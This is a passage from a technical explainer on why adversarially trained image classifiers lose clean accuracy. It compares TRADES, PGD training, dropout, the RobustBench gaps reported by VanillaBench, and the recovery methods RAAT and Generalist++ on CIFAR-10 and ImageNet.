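| Training method | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 only | Clean accuracy, extra images | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 only | Robust accuracy, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
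| Ordinary | 95.2% | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.3% | 91.8% | 45.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 63.1% |

The loss of clean accuracy relative to ordinary training on the same images fell from 7.9 to 4.6 points for PGD training and from 11.2 to 6.7 points for TRADES, about 40% in both cases. The pseudo-labels were important, since a method that used the unlabelled images only to make predictions stable under attack had just 83.2% clean accuracy.

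The loss in clean accuracy also depends on the kind of robustness. Training a network on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image raised its accuracy under such changes from 0.2% to 73.9%, and its clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on how the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training changes as the labelled dataset grows. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* found that the gap narrowed on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when data were scarce, especially on MNIST, but fell behind ordinary training as data increased. Both sets of experiments were limited to the size of existing datasets, so they cannot show whether the gap would disappear with unlimited data.

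### What the training method contributes

Yang and colleagues found that a network given PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 83.5% of clean test images, compared with 93.8% for an ordinary network. Their accuracies on clean training images were nearly the same, at 99.8% and 100%, so the adversarially trained network's lower test accuracy mostly reflected worse generalisation to new images.

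Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, recovered part of the lost clean accuracy. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.9% to 94.1%, compared with 96.7% for an ordinary network with dropout. Accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack rose from 54.4% to 62.4%. The benefit was less consistent on CIFAR-10, where dropout raised the clean accuracy of PGD training by 1.7 points but lowered its robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

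TRADES also lets the developer choose how much clean accuracy to give up, by changing the weight β on its stability term. In the example with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, suppose training minimises the clean error rate plus β times the share of answers that an attack can change. Averaging the weak features gives almost no clean error, but an attack can change nearly every answer, so the total is about β. Using the strong feature gives a total of 0.05, so training should switch to it once β exceeds 0.05.

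Real images have features of many strengths, so the change is usually more gradual. In the TRADES experiments on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell and robust accuracy rose as β increased from 0.1 to 5. Yang and colleagues tested a narrower range with ten-step PGD and the budgets in the earlier table. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| β | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet | MNIST, small network |
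|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0%, 43.7% | 92.3%, 79.9% | 99.3%, 96.6% |
| 3 | 85.6%, 46.6% | 90.8%, 82.3% | 99.0%, 96.7% |
| 6 | 84.5%, 48.6% | 88.9%, 82.1% | 97.5%, 93.7% |

Raising β sometimes moves clean and robust accuracy in the same direction. Going from 1 to 3 improved both on CIFAR-10. Going from 3 to 6 lowered both accuracies on Restricted ImageNet and on the small MNIST network, but not on a larger MNIST network.

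On CIFAR-10, limited data and the training method both contribute to the drop in clean accuracy, since adding data or changing the method reduces it. The task may also contribute, because some attacked images no longer match their labels. The task's share of the drop should grow as the attacker is allowed larger perturbations, but no experiment has separated the three causes.

### The gap on RobustBench

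To measure how much clean accuracy robust models lose, *VanillaBench* compared 186 models on RobustBench with standard models, which are trained without attacks. One comparison uses the best standard model on a public leaderboard, and another uses a standard model with the same or a similar architecture. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Gap to best standard model, all | Gap to best standard model, ten most robust | Gap to matched architecture, all |
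|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 12.01 | 5.85 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 7.71 | 5.70 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 29.47 | 21.21 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 17.88 | 13.06 | 8.52 |

The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ threat model average 93.65% clean accuracy, while the best standard model has 99.5%. On ImageNet, the ten most robust models average 77.94%, and the best standard model has 91.0%.

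These gaps reflect more than the effect of adversarial training. The best standard ImageNet model is CoCa, a large model that learns from images and text, so its lead also reflects differences in data and design. The ten most robust ImageNet models are only 4.56 points behind the median standard model trained without extra data.

Matching architectures removes some of these differences, but many of the CIFAR matches are approximate. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ threat model, only 41 of the 96 matched models have a baseline with exactly the same architecture. *VanillaBench* compares the WideResNet-70-16, for example, with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. Using only exact matches raises the average gap only slightly, from 7.59 to 7.92 points. All 30 ImageNet matches are exact.

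The matched gap for CIFAR-100 is probably too large. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy and a listed gap of 20.21 points, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. *VanillaBench* uses the same figure for the WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. With exact matches only, the average gap for CIFAR-100 is 13.96 points, but this covers only ten models.

Among RobustBench's CIFAR-10 models for the ℓ∞ threat model, MixedNUTS comes closest to the clean accuracy of the best standard model, with a gap of 4.27 points. It combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. Outside RobustBench, the CIFAR-10 transformer of Wu, Song and colleagues has 95.76% clean accuracy, a gap of 3.7 points, and the largest AdvXL network reaches 83.9% on ImageNet, a gap of 7.1 points.

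Overall accuracy can hide larger losses in individual classes. With ten equally common classes, a five-point drop in overall accuracy could come from a 50-point drop in one class. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, cites work that found that accuracy and robustness vary across classes in adversarially trained models.

### Methods that aim to recover clean accuracy

Some methods try to reduce the loss of clean accuracy without adding data. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied images that a network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the training attacks on these images improved clean accuracy when the attack strength was suitable and hardly affected robustness, whereas weakening them on other images greatly reduced robustness.

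The RAAT method therefore uses smaller perturbations for images near the decision boundary. It also makes two augmented versions of each image, attacks both and blends the results. An extra loss term penalizes differences between the network's prediction for the blended image and the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked versions. If those two predictions are 90% and 70% cat, for example, the target for an equal blend is 80%.

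*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) instead trains two copies of a network, one on clean images and the other on PGD examples. A third copy keeps a running average of both sets of weights. After 75 of the 120 epochs, the method starts copying this average back to the two networks at regular intervals. The averaged network is the final model, so running it takes no more compute than running an ordinary network. By the earlier count of forward passes, training the clean copy adds about three units to the 23 for ten-step adversarial training, or about 13%.

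The table compares the methods using ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Study | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Robust Alignment* | PGD adversarial training | 82.9% | 46.7% |
| *Robust Alignment* | Cons-AT, the best earlier method tested | 83.4% | 47.7% |
| *Robust Alignment* | RAAT | 83.7% | 47.9% |
| *Generalist++* | PGD adversarial training | 84.3% | 44.4% |
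| *Generalist++* | TRADES, β = 1 | 87.9% | 40.3% |
| *Generalist++* | Generalist, clean and ℓ∞ copies | 89.1% | 46.1% |

RAAT's lead over Cons-AT was only 0.2 to 0.3 points on each measure, about as much as results varied between training runs. Under C&W, a single gradient-based attack, the lead was 1.7 points, so a test without AutoAttack would have made RAAT look better. A version of RAAT that used a stronger training recipe with weight averaging reached 82.8% clean accuracy and 51.7% under AutoAttack, 0.9 points above the best earlier robust accuracy.

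Generalist recovers more clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* lists 93.0% for a standard ResNet-18, so Generalist reduces the gap in clean accuracy from 8.7 percentage points to 3.9. Its gain in robustness is less certain, because ordinary PGD training was slightly more robust in the RAAT experiments than Generalist was in its own experiments.

Adding a third copy trained on ℓ2 attacks raised Generalist's accuracy under ℓ2 AutoAttack from 58.1% to 63.4%, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points and ℓ∞ robustness by 2.8. The two-copy version's gains were smaller on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50 and a perturbation budget of 4/255, it raised clean accuracy from 64.0% to 65.5% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.0% to 35.9%.
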